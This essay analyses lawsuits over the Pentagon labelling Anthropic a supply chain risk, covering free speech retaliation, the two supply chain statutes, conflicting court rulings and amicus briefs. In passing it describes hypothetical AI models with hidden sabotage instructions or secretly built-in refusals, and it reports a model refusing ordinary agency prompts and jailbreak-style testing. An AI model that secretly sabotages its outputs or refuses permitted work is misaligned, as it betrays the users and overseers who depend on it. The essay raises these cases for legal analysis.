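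The coalition relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court reasoned that a social media company engages in expression when it chooses which posts to show, much as a newspaper editor does. The Court sent the disputes over the Texas and Florida laws back to lower courts without a final decision. The coalition also cited *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), which struck down a rule forcing schoolchildren to salute the flag. It imagined a Pentagon employee asking Claude whether it is patriotic to oppose a war in Iran, and suggested that if the government can dictate Claude's safeguards, it could also require Claude to answer no.

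There is some evidence that Anthropic's written values shape what Claude says. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, cites independent tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 violated its constitution only 2 percent of the time under sustained attempts to trick it.

But the theory doesn't fit the dispute well. The two usage limits were part of a policy that the Northern District of California described as "a purely contractual limit", so deleting them would not by itself have changed any of Claude's answers. The coalition would have had a better case if the department had demanded that Anthropic retrain the model.

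The theory could also hurt Anthropic, because the more convincing the claim that Anthropic expresses its values through Claude, the more reasonable it seems for the department to worry about a future model's values. In September the D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The government's lawyers in San Francisco had repeatedly cited one such incident from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice.

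Lin based her decision on what Anthropic and its chief executive had said. She did not rule on whether designing a model is a form of speech, or on Anthropic's claims that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint and punished it for petitioning the government.

### From the usage policy to the press

The coalition quoted *Houston Community College System v. Wilson* (2022) for the rule that officials may not take an adverse action in response to speech if they would not have taken it without a retaliatory motive. The plaintiff in that case lost because his fellow board members had only censured him in words, a much milder action than the government took against Anthropic.

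The coalition also cited 2025 rulings in which federal judges in Washington struck down President Trump's executive orders against several law firms. One of those firms, WilmerHale, now represents Anthropic and signed its main brief in the D.C. Circuit.

In March, though, the coalition partly helped the government by writing that Hegseth's criticisms "were all based on Anthropic's Usage Policy for Claude". If that is true, he was objecting to a contract term, as the government says.

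By June the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) and its partners had read the Michael memorandum and corrected their emphasis. They now argued that the First Amendment protects both Anthropic's design choices and its "speech about those choices". They quoted Michael's complaint that the company had "opted to publicly spat with DoW", and added that the Pentagon itself had taken the dispute to the press before Amodei's statement of 26 February. This brought their argument closer to Lin's reasoning in March, when she wrote that punishing Anthropic for bringing public scrutiny to the dispute was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*).

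Retaliation concerns what someone has already said, while coercion is an attempt to control what they say next. On coercion, the coalition relied on two Supreme Court cases:

- In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of "objectionable" books and hinted at prosecution. The Court held that this was unlawful censorship, even though the commission had no power to ban a book.
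- In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the association accused New York's financial regulator of pressing insurers to drop it because of its advocacy for gun rights. The Court unanimously allowed the case to proceed, holding that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation.

Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February was plainly a threat, but he demanded that Anthropic sign a clause, not stop talking. *Vullo* is a better match for his later ban on doing business with Anthropic, because that case also involved an official putting pressure on a speaker's business partners, as did *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), in which a sheriff had pushed credit card companies to stop serving a website. The appeals court compared this to "killing a person by cutting off his oxygen supply" and ordered him to stop.

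### Penalties outside the contract

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, conceded much more to the government than the coalition did. In its June brief, it accepted that the government may refuse to contract with a company that cannot meet its terms, and that an agency choosing a supplier must consider the ethical limits the supplier puts on its product. By that reasoning, the department could have ended its contract with Anthropic, but the foundation objected to what the government did beyond that.

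The foundation's argument rests on the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which bars the government from withholding a benefit to control someone's speech, even if that person has no right to the benefit. But the government can also decide what its own money pays for, and the foundation used two Supreme Court cases to show where that power ends. *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) upheld a ban on abortion counseling in federally funded family planning projects, partly because clinics could still offer it outside those projects. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because it controlled what they said outside the funded program.

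Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance clearly matter to a contract with the Pentagon. They are much less relevant to whether the Treasury or the Department of Health and Human Services may use Claude, yet Trump's order covered every agency.

This reasoning worked better in San Francisco than in Washington because Lin was reviewing Trump's order and Hegseth's ban, both of which went far beyond the contract. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) had made the same argument to the D.C. Circuit in April, but the designation at issue there concerned only the department's own supply chain, which makes it easier to defend under the foundation's own distinction.

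In a footnote, the coalition called even the end of the contract "highly suspect", because an otherwise lawful decision becomes unlawful if retaliation is the reason for it. That states the law correctly, but the coalition acknowledged that the department has more freedom when ending a contract and that Anthropic had focused on the designation.

The taxpayers' group also predicted damage to markets. It cited a sworn declaration that financial institutions, a national grocery chain and a pharmaceutical company had become reluctant to work with Anthropic. This is useful evidence that the penalties affected business unrelated to defense. The group argued that shutting out a leading developer would mean higher prices and worse products for taxpayers. That may be a good reason to oppose the policy, but it does not help prove that the government punished speech.

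Its claim that the measures would "cripple" Anthropic's growth is also uncertain. The government cited news reports of the company's rising revenue in April and June, but Lin gave these little weight because her injunction was already protecting Anthropic by then.

### The government's reply

Government lawyers told Lin that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue". In their view, Anthropic's refusal to sign a clause was conduct, not speech. This objection is serious because if a supplier could turn a refusal into protected speech by explaining it to a newspaper, any contractor could use publicity to avoid the consequences of a failed negotiation. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) raised a similar doubt in March, but acknowledged that officials' own words might be evidence of a motive to punish speech.

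The lawyers also argued that Anthropic's speech had not affected the outcome. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the department acted only after the company rejected its terms. They wrote that if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, the department "still would have assessed the same risk". They added that officials would not have kept negotiating after Amodei's public statements if they had wanted to punish him for speaking.

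The ultimatum is good evidence for this position. When Hegseth delivered it, Amodei had already published his essay and spoken to the *New York Times*. Hegseth did not ask him to retract anything or to be quiet in future. Anthropic could apparently have avoided the designation just by accepting the clause.

Finally, the government invoked its freedom as a customer to choose its suppliers. The military has to trust them, and it may reasonably lose trust in one that negotiates through the press. According to Law&Crime, the government's lawyers in Washington said Hegseth's concerns arose from Anthropic's "behavior over several months" and from the government's experience with Claude. On this account, Michael mentioned the press because he thought Anthropic's conduct there bore on its reliability, not because he wanted to suppress its opinions.

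This last argument weakens the claim that speech made no difference. If Anthropic's public statements helped persuade Michael that the company was untrustworthy, it is harder to believe he would have reached the same conclusion without them.

### The retaliation test

According to Calvert (2026), in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, Anthropic's case depends on whether the government punished it for "publicly expressing—and sticking to" its concerns. Expressing a concern is speech, but the government says that sticking to it in a negotiation is not. Lin separated the two with a three-step test from a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Anthropic had to show that:

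1. it had engaged in activity that the Constitution protects;
2. the government's actions would discourage "a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing;
3. the protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in what the government did.

If Anthropic showed all of this, the government had to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it lawfully could have.

Lin concluded that speech can keep its protection even when it is connected to contract talks. She cited *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that public employees need not pay fees to a union they have not joined. The Court reasoned that bargaining with the government can raise matters of great public concern. Lin also read *Vullo* to mean that officials cannot avoid the First Amendment by saying they are targeting business practices. She found that Anthropic was speaking when it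 explained its limits and the reasons for them to the department and the public. She could therefore answer the government's objection without treating Anthropic's refusal itself as speech.

The government did not dispute the second step. Lin noted that the OpenAI and Google employees and the trade associations had described the same chilling effect.

The dispute was over the government's motive. Lin pointed to Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and to the fact that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement. She also thought that announcing it on social media before the formal process had begun made little sense except to make an example of the company.

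Part of Lin's reading is open to question. Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and she took this to mean that the company had applied public pressure, because the private talks had been polite. But Trump wrote that Anthropic was trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service", which sounds more like a complaint about the contract. Michael's memorandum is stronger evidence for her reading, because he counted Anthropic's publicity among the factors that had raised the risk.

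Lin then considered whether the government would have acted the same way if Anthropic had kept quiet, and gave two reasons for thinking it had not proved this. One was the government's own theory that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. If that was the danger, signing the clause would not have removed it. The remedy Hegseth demanded therefore didn't match the risk, but this doesn't account for his ultimatum, which implied that signing would have satisfied him.

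Lin's other reason was that the same limits had been in force for two years with no mention of distrust or a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. She thought that during the continued negotiations, Michael was working toward a deal while Hegseth and Trump prepared a public punishment.

Timing alone cannot show whether Anthropic was punished for its refusal or its criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both and the punishment came the next day. The breadth of the measures is stronger evidence of retaliation for speech. A rejected contract term explains why the Pentagon would want another supplier, but not why every agency had to stop using Claude or why a defense contractor had to end all its business with Anthropic. Lin's finding of retaliation is therefore better supported for Trump's order and Hegseth's ban than for the designation, which a real loss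 of trust might at least partly explain.

### The Pickering balance

The government wanted Lin to apply a more forgiving test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which a school board had fired a teacher for criticizing the board's handling of money in a letter to a newspaper. The Supreme Court ruled for the teacher but said courts must weigh an employee's interest in speaking about public matters against the government's interest in running its services efficiently. The Court extended this approach to independent contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a case about a trash hauler who had criticized the county officials he worked for.

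Lin held that the *Pickering* test did not apply. The test gives the government more latitude when it acts as an employer or customer, for example by ending a contract. A ban covering all agencies, combined with an order to private companies to shun Anthropic, was an exercise of sovereign power, which only a government has. At the July hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that measures that go beyond managing contracts fall outside *Pickering*. The lawyer also agreed that the court should consider the challenged measures together, which made it harder to defend the designation separately from the much broader ban.

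Lin then applied the test in case a higher court disagreed with her, and Anthropic still won. The government argued that a dispute over a "single contract" was not a matter of public concern. Lin answered that Anthropic was discussing the limits on the government's use of advanced AI. She weighed that speech against a risk of sabotage that the government admitted was hypothetical, and she found the measures far too broad for that risk.

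The government's best precedent was *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), in which the Ninth Circuit declined to find that an executive order was retaliatory, even though the talking points released with it contained hostile remarks. Lin distinguished the case because that order had a legitimate basis in national security and contained no retaliatory language, whereas the measures against Anthropic contained hostile language themselves.

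At the hearing, Lin had also asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President. The government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. Lin considered the answer obvious, since criticism of the government is at the center of what the First Amendment protects.

### The D.C. Circuit's answer

On 3 September, Miller (2026) reported in *Anthropic touts district court win in appellate blacklisting fight* that Anthropic had asked the appeals court to give weight to Lin's decision, and that the government opposed the request. Three weeks later, the D.C. Circuit majority accepted the government's account of the motive. Judge Katsas wrote that the department had acted on Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not on its support for greater regulation of AI.

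Judge Henderson based her dissent on the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, according to Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case. The summary reports no view from her on speech, so her vote does not show that she accepted the free speech claim. A judge who thinks a statute does not authorize an action does not need to decide whether the action also violates the Constitution.

The courts disagree partly because they were reviewing different government actions. The D.C. Circuit could uphold Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain without approving Trump's order or Hegseth's ban, which were central to Lin's reasoning.

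The courts also asked different questions about chilled speech. In its April order, the Washington panel saw no proof that Anthropic's own speech had been chilled (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), but it was deciding only whether the company needed emergency protection. Lin's test was whether the government's actions would discourage an ordinary speaker, so Anthropic could meet it without having gone quiet.

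Katsas and Lin also described the speech differently. Katsas contrasted the refusal with Anthropic's support for AI regulation, while Lin relied on its public criticism of the department's contract demand. Hegseth could have wanted to punish Anthropic for criticizing him during a negotiation even if he didn't care about its views on regulation.

The courts do conflict on the designations, however, because both designations rested largely on the Michael memorandum. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive and that the government had not shown it would have acted without that speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the refused contract term was the reason. The different wording of the two statutes cannot explain this conflict, because the courts disagreed about why the same official took two nearly identical steps on the same day.

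## Does the supply chain law cover an American company in a contract dispute?

Judge Henderson dissented in Washington because she concluded no statute authorized the department's action, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judges Katsas and Rao disagreed, concluding that the 2018 law at issue authorized it. A month earlier, Judge Lin had ruled that Anthropic did not fit the older law, Section 3252.

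Neither law exempts Anthropic for being American. Section 4713 covers a risk from "any person". Section 3252 covers a risk from "an adversary", which Congress did not define, and Lin did not hold that an American company could never be one. The difficult question is whether a supplier that openly refuses a contract term is doing what Congress wrote these laws to prevent.

### How the two laws differ

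Congress wrote the older law in 2010 because it worried that a global market in information technology had exposed military networks to attack. The Northern District of California quoted a 2010 Senate report about suppliers introducing "counterfeit or malicious code". The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

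The 2018 law has a similar structure but broader wording.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| With what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation |
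| What it protects | National security systems and items bought for them | Information technology more generally |
| Who can use the power | The Secretary of War | The head of any executive agency |
| Advance notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it | Required, except in urgent cases |

Courts usually assume that when Congress changes the wording of an earlier law, it intends to change the meaning. "Any person" removes the need to show that a supplier is an adversary, but it does not settle the meaning of "manipulate," which was the subject of most of the disagreement in Washington. The verb can mean to handle or control something with skill, or to control it by underhand means.

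### What the Secretary has to do first

To exclude a supplier under Section 3252, the Secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". He must also notify committees of Congress and explain which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

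Under Section 4713, an agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer first make a joint recommendation, according to the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*. The agency must then notify the supplier and consider its answer before the agency head may make the written findings, which are worded almost the same as those in Section 3252, and notify Congress. Hegseth used an exception that lets an agency head facing "an urgent national security interest" act before completing these steps.

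The finding about milder measures matters because the department had several to consider. Besides ending its own contract with Anthropic, it could have kept Claude out of weapons and intelligence systems while allowing it in office software, or required every contractor to guarantee that any AI model in its products would be available for all lawful uses.

### The Foundation for American Innovation's brief

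Among the amici, the Foundation for American Innovation made the main argument about the statute. Its co-signers included the Institute for Progress, a policy group, and the AI policy writer Dean Ball. The foundation said the Pentagon's power under the law "deserves serious respect" and urged the judges to rule narrowly so that the Pentagon would keep it.

The foundation argued that Congress had defined supply chain risk in "technical, operational terms", so officials need evidence about how a product works or how someone could tamper with it, not just an opinion of the supplier. It also cited other parts of the 2018 law. One provision prevents agencies from excluding a supplier solely because it has foreign owners. Others favor reducing a risk over banning a product, and let excluded suppliers go directly to the D.C. Circuit. The foundation thought Congress would not have added these limits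 if it had wanted agencies to have "a free-floating power to disable otherwise qualified sources".

The rest of the argument was about procedure. The foundation put most weight on the finding about milder measures. It said Congress had included this requirement to make officials manage risks in a disciplined way and not exclude a supplier "by implication or inertia". It said the judges needed to decide only whether the department had made the required findings and followed the required steps by the time it excluded Anthropic. If the department had not, the foundation argued, Anthropic was "not just likely, but certain" to win. If the judges were unsure, it said, they could order the department to produce its documents from the time, under seal if necessary.

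This was a careful argument because it let judges who might be wary of interfering with the military rule against the department without deciding whether Anthropic was trustworthy. But the definition helps Anthropic less than the foundation implied, because training a language model is a technical process, and the fear that the next version will refuse military tasks is about how a product will operate.

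The foundation was also too confident about procedure. Courts can excuse an agency's mistake if it did no harm, and the department had time to repair some of its mistakes. On 19 March, a week after the foundation filed, the department sent Anthropic another notice with supporting materials. The foundation filed again in April, but the D.C. Circuit docket shows that its new brief was only 71 words longer, so it probably said little about the new notice.

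### The Acronis order

Supporters of Anthropic could also point to how rarely the government had used these powers. Microsoft had found only one public order under a related part of the 2018 law, and it was against Acronis, a Swiss-based software company. After the May hearing, Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, described the Section 4713 power as "rarely used". The only known target in more than seven years was foreign, which suggests that officials had not previously seen the law as a way to deal with an American supplier's contract terms.

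The Acronis order is weak evidence about what the law allows. It came under a neighboring provision, so it was not a precedent for Section 4713. The government can also classify its findings and its notices to Congress under Section 4713, so a lack of public cases does not prove a lack of cases. Officials first used part of the law against a foreign company, but that does not narrow its coverage of "any person." The order is better evidence that Anthropic's case was new, which is a good reason for judges to look closely at how officials justified their action against the company.

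### Three imaginary suppliers

Suppose three companies each sell the Army a language model that summarizes reports from drones. Alder has hidden an instruction in its model to ignore a certain type of vehicle. Birch's model works as advertised, but Birch's contract openly forbids the Army from using it to choose targets. Cedar's current model has no hidden defects, but Cedar trains every replacement and could build in refusals that the Army's testers might miss.

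Both laws cover Alder. Planting a hidden instruction is sabotage, and a company that does it to an army is acting as an adversary.

Birch is much harder to fit into Section 3252. It has hidden nothing, and the Army can read the clause and buy from someone else, so Birch has not subverted anything in the ordinary sense. Whether Section 4713 applies depends on the meaning of "manipulate", and it does not cover Birch if the word implies deceit. If the word means only control, Birch arguably controls the use of its product so as to "deny" one function to the Army. Even then the fit is imperfect, because the law refers to manipulating a product's design, production, operation and so on, while Birch's clause restricts the customer without changing the model.

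Secret refusals in Cedar's next model would be subversion under either law. But both laws let the government act on a risk before anyone has done anything wrong, and every AI developer trains its own future models. If the ability to alter a future model were enough to justify exclusion, the department could exclude the whole industry, so it needs some further reason to single out Cedar.

The government in effect treated Anthropic as Birch and Cedar combined. Anthropic's contract showed which uses it opposed, and its control of training gave it a way to prevent them. Bot Mutiny, citing the D.C. Circuit's opinion, reports that Michael's memorandum cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Michael also wrote that an executive's questions about a military operation had "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic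 would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested to the court that this episode was a misunderstanding.

Joel Thayer, who filed the only amicus brief for the government in Washington, put the concern more moderately after Lin's August ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, Thayer (2026) agreed that national security cannot end judicial review, but thought Lin had given too little weight to "operational uncertainty" when an important AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a sensible reason to reject a supplier's terms before signing, but the statute determines whether it also makes the supplier a supply chain risk.

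### Judge Lin's reading of Section 3252

Michael had written that Anthropic's restrictive terms gave the company "an operational veto" and that this "triggers the legal definition" of a supply chain risk. Judge Lin of the Northern District of California disagreed, holding in her August order that the supply chain law was aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms".

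The government's lawyers then fell back on the argument that Anthropic might sabotage a future model, citing its hostile statements and its questions about the operation. Lin found nothing in the record connecting those statements and questions to a risk of sabotage, and she did not think a supplier became a potential adversary because it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". If officials could apply the label to any company they found arrogant or hard to trust, the requirement that an exclusion be necessary would hardly limit them.

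Lin also found that the department had skipped steps. Hegseth had stated that milder measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had examined them. The statute requires notices to Congress to discuss the alternatives, but the six identical notices he sent to congressional committees did not. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael explained that reorganizations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for assessing AI suppliers, but the department had not changed its regulations to say so.

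The San Francisco court accepted the foundation's argument about milder measures under the matching clause of Section 3252, although the foundation is not known to have filed a brief there.

Lin's treatment of those measures has one weak point. The government said that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out if it arrived inside another contractor's product. She replied that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum, which is a good answer because courts generally judge an agency on the reasons it gave at the time. But she also cited a regulation that stops contractors from giving subcontracts worth more than $45,000 to companies the government has barred or suspended. That rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, and the government had not barred or suspended Anthropic through the ordinary process. A new clause in the department's own contracts would have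 been a more convincing example.

### The D.C. Circuit's reading of Section 4713

Anthropic argued in Washington that Congress passed the 2018 law to stop hostile states "and other bad actors". Katsas and Rao accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law requires no bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to CCIA, they read "manipulate" as skillfully arranging, operating or controlling, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow.

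A practical argument for this reading is that an officer whose software won't carry out an order during an operation has the same problem whether the developer was disloyal or conscientious. The statute's text also offers some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to introducing an unwanted function but not to extracting data or manipulating a product, so those acts may not require malice.

In response to Anthropic's evidence that it could not access a deployed model, the majority said that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot rely on AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". The problem with Cedar is that a supplier that cannot access today's model still controls what the customer will receive next year, and a military that refused every update would fall behind.

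The reply is fair, but it applies equally to OpenAI and Google, which also train their own new versions. The refused clause set Anthropic apart. The majority's reasoning therefore depends on treating a company's open objection to a use as evidence of how it will shape its product.

Henderson thought this stretched the law too far. She read "manipulate" alongside the nearby terms "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". On her reading, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking a designation.

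Her interpretation gives more meaning to the words around "manipulate". If the verb means only skillful control, it describes what every manufacturer does to its own product, and it is hard to see why Congress listed sabotage separately. The weakness in her reading is that the same list includes "extract data", which need not involve damage. But stealing data from a government system is usually secret and hostile, so it fits her description better than a published contract term does.

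The majority was also more forgiving about procedure. Anthropic had complained that the department falsely claimed urgency to avoid giving advance notice. The judges held that any error was harmless. Anthropic had responded after the further notice of 19 March, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider. The judges reasoned that because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge", it could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped.

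That is a doubtful way to measure harm. Hegseth had publicly called his decision "final" before he signed the designation, and by June he was defending it in two courts. Congress presumably required notice before the decision because a supplier has a better chance of persuading an official who is still undecided.

### How much of the difference comes from the wording?

Much of the disagreement between Lin and the majority over the definition comes from the different statutes they applied. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower Section 3252. A judge could consistently hold that Anthropic was not an adversary likely to subvert a system but was a person who might manipulate a product, in the neutral sense of "manipulate."

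The 2018 changes made the majority's broad reading possible but did not require it. Henderson read the same text and record and reached the opposite conclusion.

The laws' wording explains much less of the disagreement over milder measures, because the two laws require nearly identical findings. Lin looked for signs that officials had compared the alternatives and found only formulaic statements. The majority accepted that Hegseth had reasonably preferred "making a clean break" to an inquiry into how each prime contractor might use Claude. That inquiry would certainly have been slow, and avoiding it may be a good reason for a broad exclusion. But officials should have to show more than inconvenience to find that milder measures are not reasonably available.

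This difference may come partly from the records. The D.C. Circuit was also reviewing Hegseth's June refusal to reconsider, which he made after reading Anthropic's objections, so it may have had a fuller explanation. But in May, before that refusal, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Rao questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth, and suggested that the unpredictability of AI and his distrust of the supplier might be enough. How much judges should trust the executive on such matters is a separate question, but it clearly affected how closely each court examined the same few pages of reasoning.

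### CCIA's warning and the petition for rehearing

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said within hours of the September decision that it "should alarm any government contractor" and called the designation "a tool normally reserved for foreign adversaries" (Jones, 2026, *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*). A week later, CCIA published a longer analysis by Burke Kappler, a deputy director of its litigation center, who argued that the court had turned a "statutory shield against malicious foreign cyber espionage" into a possible way to pressure contractors.

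"Normally reserved" is a fair description of practice, but the 2018 law's text was never limited to foreigners. Kappler is more convincing about the consequences of removing hostile intent from the definition. Software companies routinely limit how many people may use a product, which countries they may use it in, and whether they may copy or modify it. Each of these terms forbids some uses, and many companies build these restrictions into the software. Read literally, the majority's definition would cover much of this ordinary licensing.

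The department is unlikely to designate a supplier over the number of users a license allows. The main obstacle would be the requirement that an exclusion be necessary and that milder measures be unavailable, but the ruling applied those requirements so lightly that contractors have reason to question how much protection they give.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing in part that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objected that the panel had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though the hearings, reports and speeches that preceded the law pointed to a different kind of threat. He conceded that such material cannot decide a case by itself,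 but noted that Supreme Court justices of differing views had recently been willing to consult it.

He is right to criticize relying on the dictionary, which can list the meanings of "manipulate" but can't show which one Congress intended. The law's history helps in choosing between them, but it is less helpful for excluding everything Congress did not discuss in 2018, when few people were thinking about language models whose makers restrict military uses.

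Anthropic's claim that the panel's decision conflicts with Lin's is weaker than it sounds, because appeals courts are not bound by trial courts and the panel had accepted her reading of the other statute. A conflict with the D.C. Circuit's own earlier decisions would matter more, and there may be one. Lin's order cited cases in which that court had required the government to give notice before designating a foreign terrorist organization or a "Chinese military company", unless it could show that early notice would harm security or foreign policy. The panel held that the department could wait to hear from Anthropic until after the designation because it needed to move quickly. But the department had given itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, and Michael was still exchanging contract language with Amodei on the morning Anthropic received the designation.

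The full court also has a reason to take the case even without a conflict. Congress sent challenges under Section 4713 only to the D.C. Circuit, so no other appeals court can interpret "manipulate" differently. The panel's definition will apply to every company that sells technology to a federal agency unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it.

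## How far should judges defer when the government cites national security?

Judges in both courts had to interpret the statute and decide how far to trust the Pentagon's reasoning. On 17 March, 149 former federal and state judges told the D.C. Circuit that it should not defer to the executive merely because officials invoke national security (Foretek, 2026, *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference*). They included appointees of both Republicans and Democrats (Gold, *Former judges side with Anthropic and raise concerns*). Gregg Costa, who led their team at the law firm Gibson Dunn, had been a federal trial and appellate judge.

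### Facts for the Pentagon, law for the courts

The former judges wrote that a claim of national security does not "displace the ordinary rules of statutory construction and judicial review", as quoted in MLex's *US judges back Anthropic in challenge to risk designation* (2026). If a security statute sets out a procedure, a court must check that officials read the statute correctly and followed the procedure. The former judges called this a "familiar judicial exercise", a phrase from *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), in which the Supreme Court told lower courts to decide a dispute about passports for Americans born in Jerusalem instead of leaving it to the executive.

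In April the former judges filed another brief, this time saying that courts owe the executive deference on national security only for judgments about facts, not for interpretations of law, according to MLex's *Former US judges say designation of Anthropic as risk goes against law* (2026).

Suppose a law lets the Navy exclude any supplier whose radios contain a hidden transmitter. Naval engineers know better than a judge whether a radio contains one and how an enemy might use it. But whether a transmitter advertised on the box counts as "hidden" is a question about what the law means, and naval officers have no special skill at answering it. The former judges thought Anthropic's case raised this second kind of question. In their view, a contract dispute with an agency could not make a company a supply chain risk under the statute, however seriously officials took the dispute.

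The Supreme Court has supported both halves of this rule. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it accepted officials' assessment that even training terrorist groups in peaceful methods could help them commit violence. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes for themselves rather than accept an agency's reading just because it is reasonable.

The rule is harder to apply to questions that mix fact and law. Whether milder measures are "reasonably available", for example, depends partly on what Congress meant by "reasonably" and partly on how the Pentagon's systems work.

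The former judges also tried to reassure the court that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic", since the company asked only that it "not be punished on its way out the door". On the same day, however, government lawyers responding to Anthropic's complaint said the company wanted "to force the government to continue to use its products and services".

### The former officials' case for pretext

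Another group of amici, former senior national security officials, argued against deference on different grounds. They included Peter Keisler, acting attorney general under George W. Bush, and John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser in the same administration. Both belong to the Society for the Rule of Law, an organization of conservative lawyers that has often criticized Trump.

According to the Society for the Rule of Law (2026), the officials told Judge Lin in March that the designation deserved no deference because it was disguised retaliation, violated the statute's requirements and harmed national security. In Washington they called it "punishment, not agency process" (Society for the Rule of Law, *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War*, 2026).

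They cited *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the commerce secretary said he wanted to add a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights. The Supreme Court found that the evidence did not match this explanation and sent the decision back. If the same is true of Hegseth's explanation, a court has no reason to defer to it even on the facts, because no one actually made the judgment it describes.

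As evidence of pretext, the former officials pointed to the order of events: demands during the negotiation, growing threats, Anthropic's refusal, and then a sudden announcement on social media (MLex, *Former national security officials say Anthropic risk designation 'pretextual'*, 2026). The Northern District of California noted that Hegseth did not say Claude was unsafe, insecure or open to compromise at the meeting on 24 February. The record in San Francisco also shows that the department had identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March, three days after he announced the designation.

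This is good evidence that the formal security case came after the decision, but weaker evidence that Hegseth had no security concern, because an official can be angry with a supplier and also sincerely distrust it. The officials' other constitutional argument, that the designation was a bill of attainder, was less promising. The Constitution bans such bills, which punish without a trial, but courts have generally applied the ban to legislatures, and Congress did not single out Anthropic.

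The officials repeated their main argument to Lin in June, according to MLex's *Anthropic risk designation 'punishment,' former national security officials say* (2026). That makes them a fifth group known to have filed in every round from March to June.

### Does punishing a supplier weaken the military?

Former officials can also speak about consequences, which judges find hard to assess. The former service secretaries told the D.C. Circuit in April that the military's civilian leaders had taken a dangerous and unprecedented step by calling an American company a security risk, and warning others away from it, for reasons unrelated to security. They thought this weakened the military's respect for law and the public's confidence in it, according to MLex's *Former US military secretaries say designating Anthropic risk weakens military* (2026).

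The secretaries had run the armed services, so they could describe how such a step affects an institution that depends on lawful orders. But they had no inside knowledge of Hegseth's decision, and they assumed that the reasons for it were unrelated to security, which was the point in dispute.

In October, Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, and other former security officials asked the full court to rehear the case. They claimed that Anthropic's position strengthens the government's lead in AI, according to Law360. This is plausible, because a military whose suppliers tell it where a model fails can avoid relying on the model there. It also gets better products if companies compete for its business without fear of being blacklisted.

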